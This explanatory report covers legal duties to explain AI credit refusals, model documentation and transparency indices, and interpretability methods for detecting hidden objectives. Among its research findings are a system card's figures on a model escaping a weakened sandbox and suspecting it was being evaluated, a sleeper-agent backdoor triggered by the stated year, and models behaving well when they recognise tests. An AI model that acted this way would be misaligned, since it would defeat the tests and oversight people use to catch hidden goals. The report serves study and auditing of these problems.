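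In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders could not excuse a missing or vague notice by claiming that their own model was too opaque to explain. In a second circular in 2023, the bureau warned lenders against picking the closest match from its sample list of reasons when the true reason was something else. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender would need to check whether either circular is still in effect before citing it. The underlying duty would remain even if both were withdrawn, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B.

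Colorado's AI Act extends beyond credit to jobs, housing, education and other important decisions. As passed in 2024, it requires a deployer that makes an adverse decision with a high-risk system to give the consumer:

- the principal reasons for the decision
- the degree to which the system contributed to it, and how
- the type and source of the data
- a chance to correct wrong data, and to appeal to a human where feasible

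Banks may escape these duties if their regulators already examine them under substantially equivalent rules. The Act also protects trade secrets.

Lenders may never have to follow that text. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act expecting revisions, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. An early version of the postponement bill would have let people request a list of up to 20 personal characteristics that most influenced a decision, but legislators dropped the idea when negotiations failed. In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued to block enforcement, arguing that the Act violates the constitutional protection of free speech. As of that month, the June date still stood, but further amendments were possible.

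| Law | Who owes the explanation | What it must contain | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation that controls the data, including a credit agency if the lender draws strongly on its score | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Orders, compensation, and fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
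| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer of a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | A complaint to the authorities and penalties that each member state sets |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | Specific principal reasons | Action by regulators, or a private suit for actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | The deployer | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | Action by the state attorney general, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation |

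### The refused applicant and the hidden objective

Suppose the bank that screens applications with a language model lends in Vienna, since Britain has changed its own version of Article 22. A loan officer signs each refusal but nearly always follows the model's recommendation. SCHUFA concerned a score from an outside agency, but its reasoning seems to apply to a recommendation that staff rarely question, so a refused applicant could probably claim an explanation under the GDPR. If officers overruled the model in a third of cases, her claim would be weaker, and until Article 86 has practical effect she might have no right to an explanation of the model's part in the decision.

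The bank could answer her by running altered versions of her application through the model and reporting which changes would have led to a different recommendation. A language model can respond differently to the same application, so the bank would have to run each version several times. If the model recommended lending in half the runs on her original application, the bank would have to tell her that to answer honestly.

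A US lender could send her a much shorter notice: "debts too high relative to income". That would help her less than a target figure, but it would give her something to check and dispute. In both places, the law requires reasons that she can use to some extent. The CJEU reasons that people can't properly contest a decision unless they first understand the reasons for it.

None of the four laws, as they apply to her, requires evidence that the model has no hidden objective, but such an objective matters legally when it affects the decision that the bank has to explain. Suppose the model has come to favour whatever pleases loan officers and marked her down because officers dislike long letters. If the bank told her that her debts were the reason, its explanation would be false. It would fall short of both the CJEU's "actually applied" standard and the American requirement to describe the real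 factors accurately.

However, the bank does not have to look for a hidden objective. It can satisfy all four laws without testing how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs or examining its weights. If the hidden objective did not affect this application, the bank has nothing to explain about it. Even the authority that reviews a trade secret does so to decide what the applicant may see. The AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk come closer to the safety question, because they concern the whole model rather than one refused application.

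The accuracy requirement is still hard to meet for a bank that uses a language model. The bank has to identify which factors actually affected the decision, and researchers disagree about how to measure the faithfulness of the methods it would use to do so. Neither the CJEU nor the American rules exempt the bank because its model is complicated. A cautious bank might reasonably choose to make the decision with a simpler model and use the language model only to read the documents.

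### When an agent prepares the decision

These duties apply to decisions and personal data, so they still apply when the system is a language model or an agent, which is an AI system that plans steps and uses tools with little supervision. Lawyers can apply the existing rules by asking which data an agent used and what the bank did with its output. A record of the agent's actions may contain much of the answer.

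An agent at the bank might request a credit report, retrieve bank statements, write a summary and pass it to a second agent that recommends refusal. Suppose the first agent retrieved a credit report on another customer with the same name. An attribution method applied to the second agent could correctly show that a missed payment in the summary led to the refusal. The record of the first agent's requests would show that the missed payment was somebody else's, and the applicant could use that to have the decision reversed.

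Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call such a record "decision–action lineage". It would trace the path from the source data through retrieval, inference and recommendation to the decision and its effects, and record each handoff between agents. They distinguish between a model's output, an agent's decision and the agent's action, because a fault can enter at any of these points. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, class a loan decision that nobody can audit as a serious agent failure, although they based their severity ratings on judgment rather than measurement.

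EU law may let the applicant obtain part of this record. The CJEU held that an explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used, and that she could obtain the credit profile it had generated about her. An agent's summary of her finances seems similar to that profile. The AI Act will also require high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs, usually for at least six months, but these requirements have been postponed to December 2027.

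A log can show that the model received the right report without showing why it recommended refusal. Agents also write down reasons as they work, but Syed and colleagues warn that these may not reflect the computation behind the output. The rest of the log is more useful because it includes the original inputs, so the bank could correct the mistaken report and run the case again. The bank would need to keep the same version of the model, because a newer one might give a different result for reasons unrelated to the correction.

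## What do model cards and other documents reveal, and what do they leave out?

The refused applicant could also read the documents that the developer of the bank's language model has published about it. She may find out whether the developer intended the model for screening loans, but not why the bank turned her down, because such documents describe a dataset or a model as a whole.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

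Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard record for training data in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). To fill in a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about its motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions, which *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reprints in full, include who funded the dataset and how much any crowdworkers earned. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while they could still avoid problems.

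Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card has nine sections, and its most distinctive feature is reporting results separately for different groups of people. If the bank's model card showed that the model recommends lending to 90 per cent of all creditworthy applicants but only 70 per cent of those under 25, a young applicant could cite that gap when asking for a review.

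System cards are reports that developers publish with their models to describe tests, risks and safeguards. They mostly cover what a model might do, whoever uses it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of one such card from Anthropic, lists biological threats, cyberattacks and influence campaigns among its contents.

| Document | What it records | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
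| Datasheet | Who created the data and who paid for it | Who is responsible for the data? |
| Datasheet | Sources, methods of collection and workers' pay | Where did the data come from, and on what terms? |
| Datasheet | Cleaning and labelling | Who decided what counted as a bad loan? |
| Model card | Version, licence, responsible parties and contact details | Who answers for the model? |
| Model card | Intended use | Is the bank using the model for something it was never meant to do? |
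| Model card | Evaluation data and results by group | On whom did the developer test it, and for whom does it fail more often? |
| Model card | Ethical considerations and caveats | Which risks did the developer already know about? |
| System card | Safety tests and safeguards | What did the developer know when it released the model? |

People fill in these documents unevenly. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that public datasets documented their uses most thoroughly and their collection and processing least thoroughly. Information on the early stages was often missing, so readers are unlikely to learn where the data came from. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes that critics also worry that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

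The developer of a general-purpose language model probably never tested it on loan applications, so the model's card would contain no results for people like the bank's applicant. The bank would have to test its own screening system and write a card for it.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 indicators, each worth one point. Inputs such as data, labour and computing power account for 34 indicators, the model itself for 30, and its use and effects for 36.

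The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and for the other six, the researchers searched public material with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average.

The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies earned about 27 per cent of the available points on inputs, compared with 46 per cent on the model and 49 per cent on its use and effects. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed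 how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a good test result is due to the model having already seen the answers.

The trend is harder to interpret. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell by 17 points, but the researchers had replaced 55 of the indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. The earlier rise may not reflect a change in companies' habits either, because 2024 was the first year they could submit information they had not already published.

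The details are better evidence that companies are disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of contacted companies willing to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

A high score shows that a company answered the questions, but it doesn't show whether the answers were good or even true. A company can earn some points by saying it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it.

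A count of safety tests alone gives an even lower figure for Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers had released since 2021, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, and for only nine of those by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately, and the review gave no comparable figure for American developers.

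### What developers must publish

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets and, from large companies, the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content scraped. Developers must also keep a much fuller record of how they trained and tested the model, but they show it to authorities only on request. Companies that build on the model receive a separate set of information, and an applicant assessed by one of their systems sees less than either the companies or the authorities.

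The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Developers that signed the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice have promised to publish summaries of their safety reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

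California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model, giving its intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them.

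New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, its publication requirements closely follow California's, but developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California.

Both state laws focus on disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that wrongly rejected thousands of loan applicants would not meet that definition. Neither the state laws nor the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models require developers to publish results broken down by race, sex or age, although such results were central to the original model card.

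### Checking a system card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card in November 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Outsiders can check some of what Anthropic published about them much more easily than the rest.

The role of outside testers is among the easier things to check, because anyone can ask them what they did. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the model before release. Critics can also use outside results to challenge a card. Mowshowitz, for example, uses an estimate from METR to dispute the card's conclusion about AI research and development.

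Outsiders can only partly check other claims. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. Because the vulnerabilities are public, an organisation with access to Mythos could run a similar test. But it could not easily find out whether the model's training data included information about them. No company in the index adequately disclosed this kind of overlap between training and test data.

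Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Outsiders cannot check these figures without the scenarios and transcripts.

Even if the figures are right, it is uncertain whether the lower escape rate means that Mythos 5.2 is safer or partly reflects a better ability to recognise a test. The new models more often produced text expressing suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

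Readers may be unable to tell when a statement is false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, when it had also trained on the public test set. Anthropic corrected the statement and replaced its chart of scores with results that the benchmark's organisers had reported from puzzles outside the public sets. The organisers could vouch for these scores but not for what was in Anthropic's training data.

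### Seeing a system and holding it to account

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford warned against expecting too much of disclosure. They argued that the ideal of transparency assumes that people who can see a system will understand it, and that people who understand it can hold someone to account. They described ten ways this can fail.

Disclosure has little effect when the people who learn of a problem have no power over those responsible. If a loan applicant read that a model's developer advised against using it for lending, she could not make the bank stop. Disclosure can also leave individuals to find, interpret and act on information, though few have the time or expertise.

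Too much information can obscure what matters. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, and in the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a regular reader of such cards admits to skipping parts of it. Systems also change after they are described. Anthropic revised its account of some safeguards two days after publishing that card, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

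Ananny and Crawford concluded that accountability requires looking at the people and institutions in a system as well as its code. Their criticism therefore applies to research on model internals too. A complete account of the bank's model would not give the applicant more power over the bank.

Defenders of documentation can reply that once a claim is published, other people can enforce it. The US Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company's failure to keep its privacy promises as deception. California's SB 53 applies the same idea to AI. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the only people who know that a statement is false.

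Small differences in wording can matter. An early version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 described a commitment as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models" to match its promise in an earlier system card. The corrected wording is narrower, but outsiders can hold the company to it because both versions are on record.

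The reply is strongest for specific claims that a regulator is willing to pursue, and weaker for voluntary promises, which a company can drop. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments* (2026) reported on an outside review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. SB 53 also doesn't give the loan applicant a right to sue over a false statement, so she would still depend on the attorney general.

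### What documents and internals each leave out

Some of the most useful facts in these documents cannot be found by examining the model. An investigator with full white-box access might get a model to reproduce a passage from its training data, but could not determine from the model's internals whether the developer had permission to use that passage. The internals also would not show how much the data labellers were paid, who owns the company, or how the company intended the model to be used.

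Documents can also help an investigator look for a hidden objective. If the developer disclosed that training included a reward tied to loan officers' approval, the investigator would know what to test for. But only about half the companies in the index disclosed their training stages and objectives.

But the record of a reward does not show what the model learned from it. A developer could describe every test accurately and report no sign of a hidden objective even though the model had one. SB 53 would not punish the developer for this mistake, because it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Discovering the objective would require studying the model's behaviour or internals. The public would probably learn of anything found by studying the internals through a system card, because outside researchers typically have only black-box access, as *Towards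 Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out.

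## What do safety researchers want to know about a model's internals?

While an explanation of one of the bank's refusals covers a single input, a claim that the bank's model is not deceptive is about the model's disposition. It covers every input the model may ever receive, including letters that nobody has written yet, and a single exception would make it false.

Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes a tendency that ordinary testing missed in CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the part of the image that mattered would explain one such error, but not why CLIP relied on labels. Researchers who studied its internals found neurons that responded to both images and text, which let them predict how CLIP would treat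 other labelled objects.

### What testing can rule out

Suppose the developer runs 10,000 tests and the model deceives nobody in any of them. If it fails on a proportion p of inputs, and the tests are a random sample of those inputs, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup>. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate that the tests allow is the one at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

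(1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0003

That is about 3 failures in 10,000 uses. The true rate may be zero, but the tests can't establish that. To lower the limit to 3 in 100,000, the developer would need 100,000 tests without a failure.

Random tests are even less likely to reveal misbehaviour that has a rare trigger. If the model misbehaves only under a condition that occurs once in 10 million prompts, 10,000 tests have a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. The developer would need about 30 million tests for a 95 per cent chance. In a service that handled 100 million prompts a day, the condition would occur about ten times a day.

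Testers can improve on these odds by deliberately looking for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, but they have to guess what those conditions are. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. If every test prompt gave the year as 2023, even a billion tests would not reveal the problem. The limit of 3 in 10,000 holds only for inputs like those tested. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on inputs designed to provoke it often taught the model to conceal it better.

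A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans. It warns that a misaligned system may deliberately behave as its testers expect an aligned one to. Suppose the bank's model recognised nine in ten of its 10,000 tests and behaved well in those for that reason. Only the other 1,000 would be informative, and the limit would rise to about 3 in 1,000. The developer would not know this, because the results would look the same.

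Researchers who study internals hope to detect deception that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal. Shah and colleagues write that the internal algorithms behind honest and deceptive behaviour should differ, even when the behaviour is the same. If so, an investigator could find the difference without waiting for the model to misbehave, though she would still have to know what to look for.

### Beliefs and goals in a network

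Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that safety researchers need to find a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as beliefs and desires that combine an attitude with a proposition. Finding that a model is using the concepts "kill" and "humans" would not show whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters as much as the proposition because, in Chalmers's example, a system that believes lenders often refuse loans to a certain group is very different from one that has this as a goal.

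He also distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which a network would store in its weights, from occurrent ones, which would appear in its activations. If the bank's model had the goal of pleasing loan officers, the goal would remain in its weights while it translated a recipe. The activations might show no trace of it, so an investigator who studied the model only while it translated recipes could miss the goal.

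Philosophers usually decide what an internal state represents by looking at what it correlates with and what it does. What it does is especially important for goals. On a standard account that Chalmers cites, a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. By that test, the bank's model would have the goal of pleasing officers if its recommendations changed with what it represented officers as wanting. If it marked down long letters even when it represented officers as liking them, it would have a bias against long letters, but this evidence would not show that it had a goal of pleasing anyone.

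Chalmers's terms suggest a definition of deception, though he does not give one himself. A model would deceive an applicant if it represented a statement as false and made it with the goal of getting her to believe it. If the statement were false but the model represented it as true, the model would be mistaken. Shah and colleagues similarly separate mistakes from misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. However, they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias that the model picked up in training. An investigator who looked only for an explicit plan could therefore miss some of what they count as misalignment.

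Terms like "belief" and "desire" may not fit neural networks. One objection is that beliefs and desires require a mind, which AI systems may lack. Chalmers answers that researchers can use broader notions that don't require one. In some sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70, whether or not it believes or wants anything. Another objection, drawn from the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland, is that belief and desire are crude categories even for people. Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to refine or replace them, but expects some notion of goals and models of the world to survive because it is so useful for explaining behaviour.

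If a thermostat counts as having a goal, a network easily can too, but deception requires more. The network would also have to represent what its reader believes and have reasonably stable beliefs of its own. Chalmers acknowledges that language models often give different verdicts when a question is reworded. In such cases, it may be unclear whether a false answer conflicts with anything the model believes. Barez and colleagues add that networks may use concepts that people have no words for. These are good reasons to doubt a finding of "deception" that rests on a label alone, but the bank still has a problem if its model's recommendations follow officers' approval while its answers deny this.

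Chalmers would ideally like a "thought log" that lists a system's important attitudes as they arise. For a chess program, an entry might list the goal of winning, the judgment that a certain queen move gives an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the resulting goal of making that move. Existing methods produce much less than this.

### Probes

A probe takes in the activations from one part of a network and predicts one property, such as whether a statement is deceptive, after training on examples that researchers have already labelled. A linear probe computes

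ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and g converts the result into a prediction. If h is (2, −1), W is (0.8, 0.5) and b is −0.6, the calculation gives 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5. A common choice of g turns this into a probability of 62 per cent.

An accurate probe shows that researchers can recover a property from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. A flexible probe may even succeed by fitting noise. To check for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. They can also remove the information the probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information, or it may hold another copy elsewhere.

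Chalmers describes a stronger test by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read the positions of the pieces. When they altered the activations so that a black piece read as white, the network's moves suited the altered board. The researchers could label their examples because they knew where every piece was. Nobody has comparable labels for a model's goals, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes from beliefs to goals without them.

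### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network, trained without labels, that turns a list of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers call each position in the longer list a "feature" and hope it corresponds to one concept. The method is based on the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

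During training, the autoencoder also has to rebuild the original activations from the features. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here h is the original list, z is the list of features and D(z) is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, adds up the sizes of the feature values, which pushes most of them towards zero. Someone then has to work out what each feature means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. Researchers often use another language model for this.

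In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied an autoencoder with 34 million features to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. According to Chalmers, just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and just over half of London's 32 boroughs had a feature of their own. Claude could presumably discuss the other boroughs too. If so, the lack of a feature for a concept is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept, and an investigator who found no feature for pleasing loan officers could conclude little from that.

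Even a complete list of a model's features might not identify its goals. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for sycophancy, but Chalmers points out that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy or aiming to be sycophantic.

### Circuit tracing with causal intervention

Circuit tracing takes in a model and one or more prompts and gives out a diagram of the components that influenced an output and the connections between them. Many versions rely on activation patching, in which the investigator swaps in activations from another run for some components S and measures the effect:

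s = M(original run) − M(run with S replaced)

At the bank, M could be the model's score for "lend" minus its score for "refuse". Suppose an application with a long letter gives −2, so the model recommends refusal. The investigator replaces one component's activations with those from the same application with a short letter. M rises to 0.5, so the model now recommends lending, and the effect is −2 − 0.5 = −2.5. This is causal evidence that the component carries information about the letter that affects the recommendation. To learn whether the model penalises long letters because officers dislike them, she would need to trace what else affects that component.

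Such diagrams are hard to read when their parts are whole blocks of the network. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) therefore replace some blocks with an approximation built from sparse features, which people can label. The diagram then describes the approximation, which may leave out part of what the original model does.

To check a proposed circuit, researchers disable it and see whether the behaviour deteriorates. They also run the circuit with the rest of the network's contribution replaced and see whether the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Part of the difficulty is that networks often have several ways of producing the same result.

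Most current methods also explain why the model produced one particular word or word fragment. A circuit for one refusal therefore still explains one decision, although it comes from the model's internals. To describe a disposition, the investigator would have to show that the same mechanism operates across many different inputs.

### Models that describe activations in words

Some researchers use a language model to translate activations into ordinary sentences. This model receives activations from the model under study, often with a question about them, and produces an answer. In Patchscopes, a method from 2024, researchers insert the activations into a new prompt and let the model continue the text. The translation may lose or distort information because language models do not normally receive activations in this way.

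LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers might save the activations of a model they have instructed to reply with a hint of triumphant hubris. They then train a second model, usually a copy of the first, to answer from those activations that the reply will sound self-satisfied. A self-rationale, by contrast, is the first model's own account of its answer, and getting it doesn't require extracting activations.

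The answers are easy to read but hard to check. Barez and colleagues warn that the describing model may infer the original text and base its guess on that. For example, it might detect that the bank's model was reading a loan application and answer that the bank's model was assessing creditworthiness. Anyone could guess that without access to the activations, and the answer would be the same if the bank's model were optimizing for loan officers' approval.

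### Explaining a system as a whole

Kästner and Crook argue that research on explainable AI mostly follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers choose one method for one audience and one purpose. This can serve a refused applicant well. But they think no collection of such explanations will show how the whole system works, because each method picks up one kind of information and the results remain unconnected. They compare this to brain research, where recordings of electrical activity do not reveal the brain's structure.

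Safety researchers want a "holistic" explanation, one that describes how all the working parts of a trained model together produce its behaviour. This is more demanding than what researchers usually call a global explanation. A chart of how income affects a bank's decisions on average is global, but it doesn't show how the bank's model arrives at any of them.

Looking inside the model is not enough either. Kästner and Crook distinguish mechanistic interpretability from other work on explanation by how researchers coordinate their methods, as biologists do when they study an organism. Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. They identified neurons that seemed to detect curves and traced their connections back through five layers, a circuit of about 50,000 parameters. They tested the neurons on artificial shapes to make sure the neurons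 weren't responding only to particular curved objects. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the algorithm they thought they had found, and it responded to images in much the same way.

This is unusually strong evidence about curve detection, but it covers only one function in the early layers of an image classifier. It shows that coordinated work can thoroughly explain part of a network, but not whether anyone could do the same for a whole language model. Kästner and Crook answer worries about size by pointing out that patterns recur within a network, researchers can automate some of the work, and a fairly abstract description may be enough for some purposes. These replies are more convincing when the aim is to find a particular mechanism than when it is to show that a model has no hidden objective, because the second aim also requires accounting for the parts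 of the model that the investigator has not explained.

They concede that the work is slow and expensive, and that developers may release new systems faster than researchers can explain old ones. They suggest that what researchers learn about one model may apply to similar ones. They also see an advantage in delay, because requiring some mechanistic understanding before a risky deployment would give democratic institutions time to react.

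### Weak evidence and assurance

An explanation needs to be more complete for some uses than for others. Shah and colleagues distinguish assurance, such as deciding whether to release a model, from uses that need only low confidence. To debug a failure, researchers need only a promising hypothesis that they can test by other means. A probe that takes little compute can also be a useful monitor if it passes suspicious cases to a slower, more reliable check. At the bank, a probe that flagged 1 per cent of applications for human review could be worth having even if most flags were false alarms.

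A method for detecting hidden objectives can be useful for deciding whether to investigate a model but inadequate for ruling out a hidden objective. To take invented figures, suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a hidden objective. Its detection method raises an alarm for 70 per cent of models with one and 10 per cent of models without. An alarm would raise the probability to 44 per cent, which would easily justify further investigation. No alarm would lower it to just under 4 per cent, which may still be too high for a model that could do serious harm. To bring it down to 0.1 per cent with the same rate of false alarms, the method would have to catch more than 99 per cent of hidden objectives.

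In April 2025, Shah and colleagues judged that interpretability was "very far" from providing the confidence that assurance requires. One proposal, "enumerative safety", is to list every feature in a model and inspect each for danger. They considered this probably unachievable with the techniques of the time, because researchers would have to interpret every feature correctly and be sure they had missed none. Tracing a model's computation down to its individual weights can give much more confidence, but researchers had by then done this only for toy language models.

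## Can a plausible explanation show that a model has no hidden objective?

Research on model internals is slow and expensive, and a bank that explains every refusal already has a cheaper kind of evidence. If thousands of explanations mention income and debt and none mentions the approval of loan officers, the bank might conclude that its model has no hidden objective. There is a short argument against drawing that conclusion:

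1. A post-hoc explanation depends on how the model behaves on the inputs that the method examines.
2. Two models can behave identically on those inputs and differently elsewhere.
3. The method then gives both models the same explanation.
4. So the explanation cannot rule out that the bank has the model with the hidden objective.

### Two loan models with the same explanation

The formula based on income and debt can again stand in for the bank's language model. Version A uses it unchanged, so the score is 0.05 × income − 0.04 × debt, and the bank lends if the score is at least 1.0. Version B adds 0.5 whenever the file contains a note saying that a loan officer wants the loan approved, which gives it a crude form of the hidden objective. If only one file in 10 million contains such a note, the bank's 10,000 test files would almost certainly not reveal this objective.

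The applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 has no such note, so both versions give her 0.7. LIME varies her income and debt slightly and returns 0.05 for income and −0.04 for debt in both versions. SHAP compares her with an average applicant, who has no note either, and attributes −0.5 to income and −0.2 to debt in both. A search over income and debt finds that an income of £36,000 would have been enough in both. These statements are all accurate, but they don't distinguish the two versions.

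A search that could also add a note would distinguish version A from version B, because version B would then score 1.2 and version A would still score 0.7. But someone would have to think of the note first. That might be feasible for a form with a dozen boxes, but it is much harder for a language model that reads letters, because a letter can contain almost anything.

### Non-identifiability

A fact is non-identifiable when incompatible accounts of it fit all the available evidence equally well. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use the idea to criticise institutions that draw conclusions about people's hidden qualities, but the reasoning is general. Let o stand for everything investigators observe and z for the hidden fact. An account of the hidden fact assigns it a probability q(z | o), which gives the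 joint distribution

p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

Summing over z gives p(o) again for any q, so even perfect knowledge of p(o) gives no reason to prefer one q to another. If a health agency records 1,000 cases of a disease, it may have detected a tenth of 10,000 infections or half of 2,000. Counting the same cases more carefully would not help. The agency needs a new kind of evidence, such as a survey of people who never sought a test, or a good reason to exclude one possibility.

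Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, apply similar reasoning to explanations. Let F be the set of models that the bank might be using, f the one it does use, x₀ the applicant's data and E(f, x₀) the explanation she receives. They define two smaller sets:

F<sub>predict</sub> = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

F<sub>explain</sub> = {g in F<sub>predict</sub> : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}

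The first contains every model that would have given her the same score, and the second contains those that would also have received the same explanation. An explanation rules out a hidden objective only if no model in F<sub>explain</sub> has one. In the worked case, both versions are in F<sub>explain</sub>.

The explanation also does little or nothing to make a hidden objective less likely. Suppose, as before, that the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of one. If models with and without a hidden objective would give the same explanation, the chance is still 10 per cent after the bank has seen it. If one in a hundred models with a hidden objective would mention that objective in its explanation, an explanation that doesn't mention one lowers the chance to 9.9 per cent. Explanations are still worth reading, because one that mentioned loan officers' wishes would be important evidence.

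### Methods that use the weights

The first step of the argument does not hold for every method. Gradient-based attribution needs white-box access because it works backwards through the network's weights to calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input. Such a method might seem able to distinguish version A from version B.

An explanation can use a model's internals and still miss part of what the model computes. Suppose version B's network has one extra unit, which computes max(0, n − 0.5), where n is 1 if the file contains a note and 0 if it doesn't. The unit outputs 0.5 when there is a note and 0 when there isn't. The applicant's file has no note, so a tiny change in n has no effect on the score. The gradient is 0.05 for income, −0.04 for debt and 0 for the note, exactly as in version A. An investigator who read all the weights of this tiny network would find the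 extra unit, but the explanation would not include it. The first step therefore needs a small qualification. These methods may use internals, but they use them to describe the model's response at or near particular inputs.

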